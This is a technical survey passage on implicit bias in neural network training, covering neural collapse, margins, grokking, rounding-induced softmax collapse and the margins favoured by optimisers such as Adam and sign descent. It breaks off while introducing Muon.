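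The theorem takes the features as given, so it does not explain why they collapse. The most common explanation uses a simplified model that treats the features of each training example as free variables, with no connection to the image. Kothapalli (2022) reviews this model in *Neural Collapse*. According to *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), earlier work on the model proved that collapse is the unique global minimum of both the cross-entropy and the squared loss when training includes weight decay. Weight decay is therefore part of this explanation of collapse and also a possible cause of the accuracy gain.

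This model cannot explain test accuracy, because it contains no inputs. Its minimum has the same shape whether the labels are correct or random. The training loss is also a poor measure of how far collapse has progressed, because *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the loss and the spread within classes converge on different time scales.

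### Whether collapse helps on new data

Papyan and colleagues listed better generalisation among the benefits of collapse. Their evidence was that test accuracy and collapse increased at the same time, which does not show that one caused the other.

In *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) attributed the gain to the margin. They proved that, in the model with free features, the smallest margin goes to infinity as the cross-entropy loss goes to zero, and derived a bound on test error that falls as the margin rises. But they did not divide this margin by the size of the weights, so its growth alone cannot account for better accuracy.

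Gao and colleagues also found evidence against a simple link between collapse and accuracy. They fixed the last layer to an evenly spread arrangement and trained the rest of the network to fit it. They repeated this with ten assignments of classes to positions and ten rotations of the arrangement, for three architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All the networks reached collapse and 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracies differed considerably. Gao and colleagues suggest that some assignments suit the data better, for example by placing cats nearer to dogs than to vehicles. Changing the arrangement also changes the course of training, as a new random seed would, so part of the differences in accuracy may be ordinary variation between runs.

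Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured collapse on test images by dividing the spread of the features within classes by the spread between class means. This ratio often fell close to zero on training images but stayed well above zero on test images for every dataset and architecture they tried. They concluded that collapse is "primarily an optimization phenomenon".

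Complete collapse on test data is a very demanding standard. Hui and colleagues point out that if the features of every new image landed on the mean of its correct class, one could extract the best possible classifier from a network trained on ten examples. The absence of complete collapse therefore doesn't show whether partial collapse helps. Papyan and colleagues found that the network's predictions on test images increasingly matched the class with the nearest mean, which can happen even if the features of those images stay spread out.

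Hui and colleagues also found that more collapse sometimes went with worse performance. They increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images and stopped each run at the same training loss. The networks trained on more data generalised better but had collapsed less on their training images. In another experiment, they trained networks to separate animals from objects, saved them at different stages and retrained each to recognise the individual classes. The more collapsed networks did worse on the new task because collapse removes the differences within a class that the finer task depends on.

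*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) found that suppressing collapse during training did not worsen generalisation. This result and the experiments of Gao and colleagues suggest that collapse is neither necessary for good test accuracy nor enough to determine it.

### Setting the margin directly

Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, tested whether the margin affects generalisation by setting its value directly. They scaled all inputs to the same length and reset the length of every layer's weights after each step. They replaced cross-entropy with a squared loss that reaches zero only when every training example has a chosen margin α. A network that reaches zero loss then has a known normalised margin, defined here as the margin divided by the product of the lengths of the layers' weights.

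The first experiment compared pairs of networks trained to have equal margins. One network in a pair learned 500 correctly labelled MNIST images, and the other learned the same images plus 1,000 with random labels, with the same target margin for all of them. The margins on the correctly labelled images were nearly identical, but test accuracy was 81% for the first network and 35% for the second.

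This is a problem for any explanation based on the margin alone. Margin bounds like the one in the first section hold for all classifiers at once, including one that has learned extra wrong labels. A bound that depended only on these margins would give both networks the same value. That value would have to be at least 65% to be valid for the worse network, so it could not explain why the better one has an error of only 19%.

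Farhang and colleagues also reversed a pattern that had seemed to support margin theory. A 2017 bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky normalises margins in a more elaborate way, based on how much each layer can stretch its input. By this measure, networks trained on true labels usually have wider margins than networks trained on random labels. Farhang and colleagues trained a network on random labels with a target margin 100 times as large as that of a network trained on true labels. The random-label network then had wider normalised margins, but its test accuracy was 10%, compared with 81% for the true-label network.

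In a more ordinary setting, accuracy did follow the margin. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images in three experiments, varying the scale of the initial weights, the target margin and the normalised margin itself. Test accuracy rose with the normalised margin in all three, and the three curves nearly coincided when plotted against it. Since the experimenters set the margin, this is evidence that it affects accuracy in small networks like these. The experiments compared finished networks with different targets instead of following one network after zero error, so they do not directly test late training.

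They explained both results with a model of very wide networks. Suppose we draw a network's weights at random, with scale σ in each of L layers, and keep only networks whose outputs on the training examples equal the labels times γ. Their outputs on a new input then follow a normal distribution with

mean γA and standard deviation σ^L B,

where A and B depend on the data but not on γ or σ. The ratio γ/σ^L plays the role of the normalised margin. If it is small, random variation between networks determines many predictions. If it is large, nearly all the networks predict the sign of A.

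For one new input, let r be the absolute value of the mean divided by the standard deviation. The share of networks whose output has the same sign as A is 69% at r = 0.5, 84% at r = 1, 98% at r = 2 and over 99.9% at r = 4. Doubling the margin therefore helps much less once it is wide, and widening it cannot correct a prediction when A has the wrong sign. This fits Lyu and Li's MNIST experiment, in which the margin grew 21-fold while test accuracy fell slightly.

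The model also implies that averaging the outputs of many networks with small margins should have the same effect as widening the margin, because averaging reduces random variation. Farhang and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST, where such averages were as accurate as single networks with large margins. The equal-margin pairs do not contradict the model, because it describes typical networks with a given margin and training on extra wrong labels selects an atypical one.

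### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

Language models can also keep improving after their training accuracy has levelled off. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model wrote eight solutions to each copy.

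When the model trained on the sail problem, its training accuracy levelled off near 100% before step 100, but its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Most of the improvement came early, since the average was 17.6% before training and 35.0% at its best. With a different training problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

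By step 1,860, the model's solutions to the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with meaningless text in several languages. It still solved 74% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, and its solutions to them remained readable.

Part of the overall improvement came from presenting answers properly. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any final answer the program could read, right or wrong, the benchmark average rose by about 11 points. Rewarding only correct answers added another 5.8 points.

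The max-margin theorem applies to a linear classifier with fixed training examples and a loss whose gradient never quite reaches zero, so it does not cover this kind of training. Here the model produces its own training data, and the reward affects the model only when it makes a mistake, because if all eight solutions to a copy are correct, none is better than average. At a training accuracy of 99.5%, about five of the 128 groups contain at least one wrong solution. If one solution in a group of eight is wrong, its weight in the update is seven times that of each correct one, with the opposite sign.

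Wang and colleagues included an entropy bonus in the loss. The bonus rewards the model for varied output, which helps it keep making these mistakes. Without the bonus, average performance improved little after step 150, so implicit bias alone does not explain the late gain. Weight decay had no significant effect, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that their result differs from grokking, the abrupt late gains seen in some small networks.

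### Replications and newer measurements

The late gain did not appear reliably in other models. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began to get worse before step 200 in almost every setting. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got worse after about 100 steps of training on one problem, though it improved for longer when trained on four or sixteen.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles. Training on one example generally helped with the task it came from, but broader gains depended on the model already being good at the tasks. Qwen may also have seen some of the benchmarks before. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for Llama. Wu and colleagues doubted that leakage explains the results, because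 training with random rewards also helped on tasks where they found no sign of leakage.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) separated the gains made before the training reward levelled off from those made after. They trained on eight problems, sampled at random from each level of difficulty, and counted the reward as level once it reached 99% of its maximum. The table shows how training on mathematics problems changed accuracy on MATH500.

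| Model | Step when reward levelled off | Gain before (points) | Further change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |

The last column should be the best later result minus the result when the reward levelled off. This difference cannot be negative, but the Llama figure is, and Rahman and colleagues do not explain why. Picking the best of many checkpoints also tends to exaggerate a lasting gain, so even the small Qwen figures may be too high.

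Late gains were larger in a few other cases. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on eight graph puzzles, gained 10.1 points on one type of puzzle by training step 29 and up to 7.1 more afterwards. In general, though, models whose reward levelled off quickly generalised poorly. Rahman and colleagues found that these models often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them, and interpreted this as memorisation.

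Training on a larger set can also stop improving validation accuracy long before the model has learned the whole set. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. After the fifth epoch, the model's success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its accuracy on validation problems stayed at about 72%.

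## Test accuracy that arrives long after memorisation, 2022 to 2026

On image benchmarks, a network usually has most of its test accuracy by the time its training error reaches zero. On small arithmetic problems, however, a network can memorise its training examples while its accuracy on new ones is still at chance, and reach nearly perfect test accuracy only after hundreds of times more training. Researchers call this delayed generalisation, or grokking.

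### The division table

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to divide modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 3/5 is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. They trained the network on a random half of the 9,312 entries in the full division table. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network could learn how the symbols were related only from the equations.

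Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table hardly improved before step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to come close to 100%. The loss on that half rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell again. In the CIFAR-10 run of 2018, the validation error gave a reason to continue training when the validation loss did not, but here neither gave one until about step 100,000.

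The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. On another table, which combines permutations of five objects, the network needed 40 to 50% more steps for each percentage point of data removed between 30% and 25%, or five to eight times as many overall. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised within the step limit, even with 95% of the table.

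Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalise, compared with most of the other changes that Power and colleagues tried. But they left it out of the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin. An account that relies on weight decay therefore cannot explain that run, though it may explain many other cases of grokking.

### From fixed features to a wider margin

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that homogeneous networks with large initial weights and small weight decay λ switch sharply to a different solution late in training. They studied gradient flow on the training loss plus (λ/2)||θ||². The weights θ start at a large multiple α of a fixed vector, and the network initially outputs zero for every input. Training then goes through four stages.

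1. Because the weights are large, the network starts in the kernel regime, where tiny relative changes fit the training data. It approaches the max-margin solution for its fixed features.
2. Weight decay shortens the weight vector to about α exp(−λt), while its direction barely changes. In a network of order L, the effect of a given relative change on the scores shrinks in proportion to (α exp(−λt))^L. For α = 100 and L = 2, this factor is 10,000 at the start and 100 halfway to the switch.
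3. At time (1/λ) log α, the factor reaches 1. Tiny changes can no longer fit the data, so the weights have to turn substantially, and the features change with them.
4. Shortly afterwards, the direction of the weights comes close to a KKT point of the margin problem for the whole network.

The theorem holds in the limit of large α. In that limit, the network is still a kernel classifier at, for instance, 99% of the switching time, and comes close to a KKT point before 101% of it. For moderate α the change is less abrupt, because the switching time is not much longer than the time the weights take to shrink by a factor of e. At α = 100, the first is 4.6/λ and the second is 1/λ. The proof also requires smooth activations, which excludes the ReLU, and a KKT point may not have the widest margin.

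Lyu and colleagues nevertheless saw the predicted behaviour in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. The network fitted the training data within a million steps and jumped to 100% test accuracy at around ten million. With their step size of 0.002 and weight decay of λ = 0.0001, a time of 1/λ corresponds to five million steps, so the jump came on roughly the predicted timescale. Larger initial weights delayed the jump and stronger weight decay brought it forward, though with too much decay the network could no longer fit the training data.

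Whether the late solution is better than the early one depends on the data. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer diagonal network on inputs with 100,000 entries of +1 or −1, only three of which determined the label. The early solution has the largest Euclidean margin, and its generalisation guarantee requires on the order of 300,000 examples. The L1 max-margin solution, which the theory suggests for the late phase, requires only about 100, up to constants. With 256 examples, the network first memorised them and later reached 100% test accuracy.

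They also constructed the reverse case, with 32 training examples from two classes separated by a wide Euclidean margin. Test accuracy soon reached 100%, then fell to nearly 50% after the switch, which they called "misgrokking". The same change of implicit bias can therefore raise or lower test accuracy.

### Removing the weight decay

Even without weight decay, the theorems for homogeneous networks lead to a KKT point, so test accuracy should eventually rise. Lyu and colleagues checked this on modular addition, using step sizes inversely proportional to the loss to follow gradient flow much further. Test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% as the gradient flow time went from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The rise was gradual even on a logarithmic scale, and came exponentially later than the fit to the training data. This delay is consistent with the logarithmic rates for linear classifiers, and is too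 long for any computer to simulate with a small fixed step size.

The million-step run by Power and colleagues also used no weight decay, so something else must have sped it up. One candidate is its optimiser, Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient and so keeps the steps from shrinking in proportion to the loss.

### The length of the weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had earlier attributed grokking to the length of the weight vector. They found the lowest test loss in a limited range of lengths, whereas the training loss was close to zero at every length above a certain point. A network whose weights start above that range fits the training data at once, but generalises only after weight decay has shrunk them into it. If the length shrinks like exp(−λt), going from r₀ to r takes time log(r₀/r)/λ.

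In an experiment where one small network learned to imitate another, the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the weight decay, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on it. With initial weights at half the usual scale, there was no delay between fitting and generalising at any setting. Enlarged initial weights also produced delays on tasks that normally show none, including film reviews, molecular properties and a subset of MNIST. With initial weights six times the usual size, a network fitted 1,000 film reviews within 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000 steps.

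These experiments cannot distinguish the length account from that of Lyu and colleagues, since both predict a delay proportional to 1/λ. They differ on networks whose weights keep growing. If generalisation requires the weights to shrink into a certain range, such networks should not grok, but some did in later experiments.

Lyu and colleagues also objected on theoretical grounds that a homogeneous network can represent the same classifier with weights of any length, so length alone cannot make its labels right or wrong. Length can still affect the labels through training, as it does in their own theorem. This may also explain the strongest result in *Omnigrok*, where holding the weights at a small fixed length almost eliminated the delay on an arithmetic task.

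### Learned features and learned algorithms

Kumar and colleagues (2024) attributed grokking to the move from fixed to learned features, whether or not weight decay causes that move. According to Lyu and colleagues, Kumar's group could control how long a network stayed in the kernel regime by changing the scale of its output, and its test accuracy during that time by changing how well the initial features matched the true labels. If the initial features already suit the task, then test accuracy should be high from the start, however long the weights are. The length account does not make this prediction.

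The account also allows grokking without regularisation, which Kumar and colleagues observed in shallow networks trained with the squared loss. The squared loss has a finite target for every score, so training cannot keep lowering it just by scaling the scores up. Other researchers later found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in these settings, so the move to useful features is not guaranteed.

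Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead looked at what a network computes after it has grokked. They found that a transformer trained on modular addition had learned to add with trigonometric functions. For addition modulo 113, such a network represents a number a by the sine and cosine of 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k. The addition formulas for sines and cosines then give each possible answer c a score of

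cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

This score is largest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. For k = 1 the neighbouring answers score 0.998, so the network adds the scores for several values of k to separate the correct answer more clearly from the others.

This account predicts which structure will form inside the network. It also predicts that researchers can measure the structure's growth before test accuracy jumps, so the sudden rise comes at the end of a gradual process. But Lyu and colleagues point out that it does not explain why the structure grows. In a later review of the post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda also noted that the small model and clean task made the analysis unusually easy, so equally clear measures may not exist for larger models.

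The algorithm and the margin may describe the same solution. Morwani and colleagues (2024) derived formulas for the final weights of two-layer networks on algebraic tasks by assuming that training ends at the widest margin. If they do describe the same solution, the implicit bias explains why training favours the algorithm, and the analysis of the network explains why a wide margin on this task gives correct answers.

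### When rounding stops the training

In exact arithmetic, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent can keep changing the direction of the weights forever. On a computer, rounding can reduce the gradient to zero and stop these changes. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argued in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that this is why many networks fail to grok without regularisation.

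Prieto and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that, after memorisation, scaling up the weights of a homogeneous network lowers the loss without changing any decision. They found that updates soon pointed largely along the existing weights, with a cosine of up to 0.9 in the output layer, so the scores grow quickly while the decisions change slowly.

The growth eventually causes a rounding error in the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. If the correct class's score is 17 higher than the others, the softmax calculation adds exp(−17), about 0.00000004, to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to exactly 1, so the computed loss and the gradient for the correct class's score are both zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

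"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" reports experiments on addition modulo 113 without regularisation. With enough training data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when softmax collapse set in, which happened later in 64-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic. With only 40% of the addition table as training data, the collapse came before test accuracy began to rise. Setting the gradients of the correct class to zero by hand had a similar effect to the rounding error that causes the collapse.

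Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that equals x + 1 for positive scores and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With this StableMax function, networks grokked without weight decay even as their weights grew substantially, which contradicts the simplest form of the length account. But StableMax also gives the loss a polynomial tail, so the weights can grow much faster than logarithmically and the limiting direction may change. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of rounding.

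A second intervention removed from each gradient the part that points along the weights:

∇L − (θ·∇L / ||θ||²) θ.

When updates were restricted to directions at right angles to the weights, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 without a phase of memorisation and reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. This supports the claim that scaling up the weights causes the delay. However, small steps at right angles to the weights also keep their length almost constant, so the result fits the explanation based on weight length equally well. Under either explanation, weight decay helps because it opposes growth in the direction of the existing weights. A delay remains even with weight decay because, early in training, scaling up the weights still lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the weight decay penalty.

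### Spikes that move the network

Rounding errors can also restart learning. Thilak and colleagues (2022) observed "slingshots", in which long stretches of almost zero loss alternate with sudden spikes, often accompanied by jumps in test accuracy. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, traced the spikes to softmax collapse, in which rounding error removes the gradient for the correct class but leaves small gradients for the wrong classes. These remaining gradients push the output weights and the features in opposite directions, each reinforcing the other, until the correct class no longer has a large lead on some training examples and its gradient returns.

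By then Adam has adapted to tiny gradients, so it takes a step about 40 times larger than before, which raises the loss to the level of random guessing. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic eliminated the spikes. On division modulo 97 without weight decay, each spike brought an increase in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Power and colleagues used the same task and optimiser for their million-step run, so rounding errors may have helped produce the best-known example of grokking.

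In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) provided a cleaner test than StableMax by rearranging the calculation to avoid the rounding error without changing the loss. On the task a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the standard version reached 61% test accuracy before a spike reduced it to 23%. The corrected version continued smoothly to 85%, so late improvement does not depend on the spikes. They suggest that spikes help mainly in networks that normalise the signal before the output layer, where each spike increases the norm of the weights and so makes later steps smaller relative to the weights.

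The next table gives their results for addition modulo 31 with weight decay. The second column shows how far the correct class must lead all other classes combined before its standard gradient becomes zero.

| Number format | Lead at which the gradient vanishes | Test accuracy, standard (%) | Test accuracy, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 5.5 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 94.3 | 100.0 |
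| 64-bit | 36.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With weight decay, rounding only slowed and weakened grokking. The lead also stops growing on its own at about log(1/ε), where ε is a small constant Adam adds to the gradient size before dividing by it. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the lead stops at about 18.4, just beyond the 32-bit threshold, which explains why the standard version has trouble there.

Barron and colleagues consider such extreme leads uncommon in large-scale training, but some very predictable words do produce them. When Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 110 million parameters, about 3% of the tokens in each step had a computed loss of exactly zero.

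### Delay in linear models

Grokking does not require a deep network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, reported it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which are closely related to kernel machines. They also induced it on arithmetic tasks by adding input dimensions that contained spurious information.

In regression, a delay can come from how researchers define accuracy. Levi and colleagues (2024) counted a prediction as correct when its squared error was below a small threshold. If the test loss is 100 times the training loss and both halve every 1,000 steps, the test loss crosses any such threshold about 6,600 steps after the training loss does.

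Classification has no such threshold, but a delay is still possible. Beck and colleagues (2025) found one in logistic regression near the edge of linear separability. A small example shows how such an edge can cause a long wait. Suppose each input is a single number x, every label is +1, and the score is wx + b. A share q of the training inputs are at −1 and the rest are at 1. The right rule is to ignore x and rely on the intercept b. Gradient flow on the average exponential loss, starting from zero, gives the two kinds of training example the scores

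w + b = log(1 + 2(1 − q)t) and b − w = log(1 + 2qt).

Both are positive once t exceeds zero, so the training error is zero from then on. But a new input at −3 gets the wrong label until t is about 1/(2q²), which is 5,000 for q = 1% and 50 million for q = 0.01%. The delay grows as q shrinks. If q were zero, w alone could separate the training data, and the new input would never get the right label.

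Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, found a delay on data with a fixed margin, using plain gradient descent and the exponential loss. They drew points from a square with sides of length 10 and split them by a line through the origin, so the correct intercept was zero. With equal numbers in the two classes, the intercept at first stayed near zero. After about 100 epochs the support vectors dominated the gradient. If one class had more of them, they pushed the intercept away from zero, towards

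½ log(n₊/n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of support vectors in the two classes. With a third more in one class, the formula gives 0.144, and the measured value was about 0.14. The boundary's distance from the origin is |b|/||w||, so the error disappears only as w grows, at a logarithmic rate.

Accuracy on ordinary test points reached 100% within about 100 epochs, but accuracy on test points within 0.01 of the true boundary fell to 50% and recovered only after about a million epochs. The simulations are the main evidence for this delay. The paper also proves a lower bound on the waiting time, but for an intercept of 0.14 that bound is barely more than one step.

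Vedantam and colleagues saw the same drift in the output intercept of a deep network that distinguished 4s from 9s in MNIST. Its test accuracy stayed near 100%, and they write that "we do not observe grokking in its usual form". The delay in their network affects only inputs very close to the decision boundary, whereas the network trained on half of the division table showed little sign of generalising to any of the other half for about 100,000 steps.

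## How Adam, Muon and other optimisers change which margin is maximised

Most of the theorems so far describe gradient descent, but engineers usually train large networks with other methods, especially Adam. Two methods can fit the same training set perfectly and end at different decision boundaries, because each widens the margin in a different norm.

### Each norm has its own best step

Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of the same size in a chosen norm. With the Euclidean norm, the step follows the negative gradient, as in gradient descent. With the L1 norm, it changes only the weight with the steepest slope, as in coordinate descent. The max norm measures a step by its largest change to any single weight, so every weight can move by the full amount. The best step does this, moving each weight up or down according to the sign of its slope, and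 the method is called sign descent.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that on separable data, steepest descent on the exponential loss approaches the largest margin in its own norm. The result holds for linear classifiers with any norm and any starting point, provided the steps are small enough. The proof extends the earlier argument about the logarithm of the loss L to other norms. If γ is the largest margin in the chosen norm, a small step of size s in that norm lowers log L by about γs or more but increases the norm of the weights w by at most s, so the margin again approaches γ.

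For the single training example at (2, 1) from the section on boosting, sign descent gives a third classifier:

| Norm | Method | Direction of w | Score of a new input at (−2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | −2 |
| Euclidean | Gradient descent | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Max | Sign descent | (1, 1) | +1 |

The weight vector (1, 1) has a larger margin than (2, 1) in the max norm (3 against 2.5) but a smaller one in the Euclidean norm (2.12 against 2.24). The training example alone does not determine which boundary is right. Sign descent classifies every new input correctly if the true label is the sign of x₁ + x₂, and gradient descent does if it is the sign of 2x₁ + x₂.

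More than one direction can also have the largest margin. For the training examples (1, 0) and (0, 2), every w = (1, b) with b between ½ and 1 has the largest possible max-norm margin, which is 1. In such cases the theorem determines the final margin but not the classifier.

The exponential loss is essential here too. Gunasekar and colleagues trained a linear model on two examples with the squared loss, using steepest descent in a norm between the L1 and Euclidean norms. The solution depended on the step size, and even with very small steps it was not the solution closest to the starting point in that norm.

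AdaGrad divides each entry of the gradient by the square root of the sum of its past squares. On separable data these sums stay finite, so the scaling of each weight's updates settles at a value that depends on early training. The starting point and step size can therefore affect AdaGrad's final direction.

### Adam and its stability constant

Adam replaces AdaGrad's sums with running averages that gradually forget old gradients. For each weight with current gradient g, it computes

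m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

and then changes the weight by −η m/(√v + ε). The stability constant ε prevents division by zero and is usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradient changes slowly, m is close to g and √v is close to |g|, so the step is roughly

−η g/(|g| + ε).

When |g| is much larger than ε, this is a step of size η in the direction that lowers the loss, as in sign descent. When |g| is much smaller than ε, it is −(η/ε)g, an ordinary gradient step with a very large step size.

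For linear classifiers trained on separable data with full-batch gradients, the margin Adam maximises depends on ε, the small constant in the denominator of its update. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?*, proved that Adam with a fixed positive ε and small enough steps converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam without ε reaches the largest max-norm margin. The results differ because the gradient goes to zero during training, so any positive ε eventually exceeds it and Adam turns into gradient descent, which doesn't happen when ε is zero.

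The max-norm result also comes with a faster rate. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the step size shrinks like t^(−a), the margin gap shrinks at least like a power of 1/t for every a between 0 and 1, but only like 1/log t for a = 1. In their experiment on 50 random points in 50 dimensions, Adam reached the largest max-norm margin within a million steps, both without ε and with ε = 10⁻⁸, the value engineers use. The theorem without ε therefore described the ε = 10⁻⁸ run better than the theorem that includes ε. They chose this dataset from ten because the two solutions differed most on it.

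### How long the first phase lasts

The example at (2, 1) shows why the Euclidean limit can take so long to appear. Suppose each weight follows the approximate step above, in the limit of small η, starting from zero with the exponential loss and ε = 10⁻⁸. The equations have an exact solution:

| Time t | Training loss | Angle of w |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 10⁻⁸ | 44.4° |
| 28 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 41.6° |
| 2 × 10⁷ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.1° |
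| 2 × 10¹³ | 10⁻²² | 33.5° |
| Limit | 0 | 26.6° |

At first w points at 45°, the max-norm direction. By t = 28 the gradient is about a hundredth of ε, so the steps are nearly proportional to the gradient, but w has turned by less than four degrees. The classifier still labels the new input at (−2, 3) as +1 until t is about 7 × 10¹², when the loss is near 3 × 10⁻²².

*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, published in September 2026, proves that the same separation occurs in general for full-batch Adam on linear classifiers if ε is small enough. When the steps become gradient-like, w still has nearly the largest max-norm margin, and its length is of order log(1/ε). It has to move a comparable distance to change direction noticeably, but it now moves as slowly as in gradient descent, and the distance it covers grows only like the logarithm of the summed step sizes.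 If the step size shrinks like 1/√t, the steps become gradient-like after a number of steps of order log²(1/ε), but reaching a Euclidean margin clearly above that of the max-norm solutions takes a number that is a power of 1/ε. If the step size shrinks like 1/t, the steps become gradient-like after a number of steps that is a power of 1/ε, and reaching the larger Euclidean margin takes a number exponential in such a power.

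The paper tested this on eight synthetic datasets. At the smallest constant, ε = 10⁻¹¹, the steps differed from scaled gradients by only about 6%. On average, 83% of the gap between the max-norm solution's Euclidean margin and the largest possible Euclidean margin still remained.

These timescales may also explain an earlier experiment by Soudry and colleagues, in which Adam kept getting closer to the Euclidean direction but had not reached it after two million steps on a synthetic dataset. Wang and colleagues attributed this failure to a large step size and an unusual dataset, and saw rapid convergence on another.

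Weight decay changes the analysis because it keeps the weights finite. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. If a weight takes sign-like steps of size η and shrinks by a fraction ηλ each time, its magnitude cannot grow beyond 1/λ. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Xie and Li that if AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimising the loss subject to a bound on the max norm of the weights.

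### Mini-batches

Wang and colleagues proved that plain stochastic gradient descent with small fixed steps still reaches the Euclidean max-margin direction, with or without momentum, so using small batches hardly matters in the long run. Sign descent is more sensitive to batch size, because the average of the signs of several batch gradients can differ from the sign of their average.

*The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) gives a simple case in which sign descent fails completely when it uses one example at a time. After each input is multiplied by its ±1 label, one version of the data has the inputs (1, −½) and (−½, 1). The vector (1, 1) classifies both correctly, and sign descent on the full training set moves w straight towards it. With one example at a time, a step on the first input always moves w along (1, −1), and a step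 on the second moves it along (−1, 1). If w starts at zero, it stays on the line through these two points. The two scores are then always zero or opposite in sign, so no choice of step sizes can make both positive.

Momentum helps because it averages the gradients of several batches before taking the sign. Suppose an epoch contains k batches, the momentum coefficient is β, and the absolute entries of every input add up to at most R. Li and colleagues proved that steepest descent then reaches a margin of at least

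γ − 2(1 − β)k(k² − 1)R,

if this is positive. The guarantee is very conservative. With ten batches and β = 0.99, it subtracts 19.8R, although γ cannot exceed 2R. In their simulation with ten batches, steepest descent in the Euclidean norm still reached the max-margin solution at β = 0.99, but not at 0.5 or without momentum. They also proved that variance reduction, which corrects each batch gradient using a full gradient computed once per epoch, recovers the exact full-batch margin for any batch size.

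Adam's limit can depend on both the batches and the data. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the Euclidean max-margin classifier when processing one example at a time, while full-batch Adam favours the max-norm margin. One reason is that, with single examples, v averages their squared gradients, so √v can be much larger than the absolute value of the average gradient, and dividing by √v no longer produces a sign. The same paper proves that Signum, which takes the sign of the momentum average, reaches the max-norm margin for any batch size. Li and colleagues note that this proof assumes the batches repeat in the same order every epoch.

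### Muon

Adam treats the weights of a layer as a list of separate numbers. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024 and others have since used to train large language models, treats them as a matrix. Any matrix G has a decomposition

G = UΣVᵀ,

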